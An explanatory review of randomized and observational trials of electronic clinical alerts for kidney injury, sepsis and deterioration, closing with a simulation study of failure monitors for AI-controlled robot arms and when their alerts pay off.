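Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, causes no symptoms, and staff often miss it even though a routine blood test reveals it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomized 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For about half of them, a pop-up alert appeared when a doctor or another prescriber opened their record. For the rest, the system logged the same alerts without showing them.

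The pop-ups changed staff behavior a little. Staff ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with visible alerts and 34.8% of the others, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% compared with 63%. But 21.3% of patients with visible alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the others. The alert was accurate, since it reported a measured change in the blood, but it did not improve these outcomes, probably because kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment.

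This result does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction in bad outcomes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 7% reduction to a 13% increase. The hypothetical hospital system above reduces serious harm by about 5% among patients with alerts, an effect that a trial of this size would probably miss.

The most worrying result came from the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. There, 59 patients with visible alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without them (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with visible alerts than without. Across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

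Wilson and colleagues found no explanation for the deaths in the extra fluids, medications, the type of staff who received the alert or the number of other alerts. They consider chance unlikely (p = 0.003) and point out that the death rate at these two hospitals had also been 8.6% in the two years before the trial. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the data. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and the p-value does not account for that choice.

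The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test, and it is too uncertain to show that the alerts caused any deaths. But the hospitals enrolled patients without asking for consent on the assumption that an informational alert carried minimal risk, and that assumption now looks doubtful.

A more specific alert may work better. In a later trial with more than 5,000 patients, alerts went to doctors whose patients were taking drugs that could make their acute kidney injury worse. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that doctors stopped more of these drugs, and that outcomes improved in a subgroup of patients. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with fewer patients getting worse, but not with fewer deaths.

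### The sepsis-screening trial

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a much simpler sepsis rule than Epic's. It alerts when a patient shows at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The trial covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. All the wards began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones at different times, in random order. This stepped-wedge design lets a hospital introduce a system everywhere and still have a comparison group.

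Critical Care Reviews summarizes the results for about 60,000 patients. Of those on wards with visible alerts, 3.2% died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent alerts. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The two results differ because patients with visible alerts came later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and more of them had COVID-19. This can hide a benefit, as in an invented example. Suppose that without visible alerts, 2.8% of patients would die in the first half of a trial and 3.9% in the second. Three-quarters of the patients with silent alerts arrive in the first half, and three-quarters of those with visible alerts arrive in the second. Even if visible alerts cut deaths by 15%, the death rate is 3.1% in both groups.

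The adjustment is therefore legitimate, but the estimated benefit depends on its accuracy. If the statistical model overestimated how much riskier the later months were, the analysis would show a benefit that did not exist.

Other adjusted results were worse with visible alerts. The odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest were 24% higher, of starting dialysis 20% higher, and of a *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, 30% higher. However, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. The harms come from the same kind of analysis as the adjusted fall in deaths, so anyone who accepts that fall has reason to take the harms seriously too. The trial also counted only deaths in the hospital, and Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the article for leaving this limitation out of its conclusion.

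### Trials of AI alerts

The strongest recent result for an AI alert comes from CONCERN, which uses machine learning to find signs of deterioration in nurses' notes and charting. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a trial randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in units without it. That is one death prevented for every 250 patients. Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs change much, so the system may help by alerting doctors who aren't yet concerned.

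*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomized trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, of an AI system that reads electrocardiograms and warns about high-risk patients. The warnings reduced deaths, which was the trial's main goal.

Two smaller randomized trials measured how fast patients with sepsis got antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that a warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from 3.0 to 2.3 hours among 598 emergency patients. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of the hospital. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert cut the median time only from 50 to 46 minutes. Staff there were already fast, so the alert could save little time.

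Studies without randomization often report larger effects, but their comparisons are weaker. At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced an Epic model that predicts deterioration, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. That is a 24% drop in the odds of death, or 18% after adjusting for the patients' risk, which suggests the later patients were less ill to begin with. Other changes in care over the same period could explain some of the remaining drop.

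Even weaker evidence comes from comparing patients whose alerts got a response with patients whose alerts did not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, published in January 2026, made this comparison in 2,906 patients. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the rest, a difference of about 16 arrests. Staff may have responded more often on quieter or better-run wards, where they had more time, and some patients may have had an arrest before anyone could respond. Both groups received alerts, so the study can't show what would have happened without them. The same weakness affects the often-cited finding that quick responses to TREWS, another sepsis alert, are associated with lower mortality.

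Even the randomized trials disagree, perhaps because staff could do more in response to some alerts than others. The kidney alert warned doctors of a condition with no standard cure, whereas the Saudi alert concerned a treatable one and went to both nurses and doctors, whom the hospitals had trained to respond. In the Saudi trial, nurses acknowledged 73% of visible alerts, and patients were about twice as likely to receive fluids within 12 hours. The trials also differ in how ill the patients were and how good their care was without alerts. No trial has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

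Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, published the plan for a stepped-wedge trial in October 2026.

### Comparing each alert with no alert

Hospital trials can only compare groups, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an alert, but researchers can run the same case both ways in a computer simulation. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A separate monitor tracks the robot and issues an alert when a task seems to be failing.

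The researchers saved the state of the simulation every few steps and ran it forward several times from each saved state. In some runs the robot simply continued. In others it first carried out a fixed recovery routine, which included backing away and, in some cases, opening its gripper. The study covers 1,562 task attempts and 128,340 of these continuations.

How much an alert could help depended heavily on the action it triggered. In one of the two main conditions, 66 attempts failed. Only 14 of them included a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it continued, but 33 included such a moment if it used the recovery routine instead. For a deliberately weakened robot, the routine lowered the number from 51 to 41 of 87 failures.

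A third possible action is to stop, reset everything and start again. A reset costs 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. Since a failing robot would run until its time limit and need a reset anyway, stopping it early only saves time. The benefit of the alerts cancels out at this false-alarm rate:

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures caught × saving per failure) / (successful attempts × loss per false alarm)

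In the same main condition, 137 of every 1,000 attempts fail. One monitor, which alerts when the robot's hand has not moved much for a while, catches 121 of them and saves about 0.09 units each time, or 11 units in total. A false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded and loses 1.24 units. The monitor therefore breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, or 9 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts. Its rate is 7.25%, or 63 false alarms, which together lose 78 units. Even a detector that caught every failure at the start would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

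Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested several monitors, each on up to four sets of attempts, for 15 combinations of monitor and set. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favored the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts. But in all 15 combinations, the monitor did not show a lower cost than never intervening.

The monitors looked better when compared with random alerts at the same rate, which 5 of the 15 beat. But random alerts do harm, so a monitor can beat them and still be worse than no alerts. The researchers showed this by reversing one monitor's scores, so that it alerted when the robot was moving normally. The reversed monitor beat random alerts on all four sets.

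Accuracy was also misleading because every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps could perfectly separate failures from successes by the end. The hand-movement monitor's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.98 to 0.64 when it was computed from only the early part of each attempt.

Triggering the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost of the alerts by a factor of 3 to 13, with no change to the monitors, but the alerts still showed no benefit in the two main conditions. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and action gave no alerts. Alerts were more useful when failures were common. On the weakened robots, one monitor reduced costs in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed.

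These results depend on failures being harmless. The simulated robots broke nothing and hurt nobody, and the researchers chose the costs themselves. If every early stop also prevented damage costing as much as one reset, the hand-movement monitor's alerts would save about 131 units per 1,000 attempts and lose 78, so they would be worth having.
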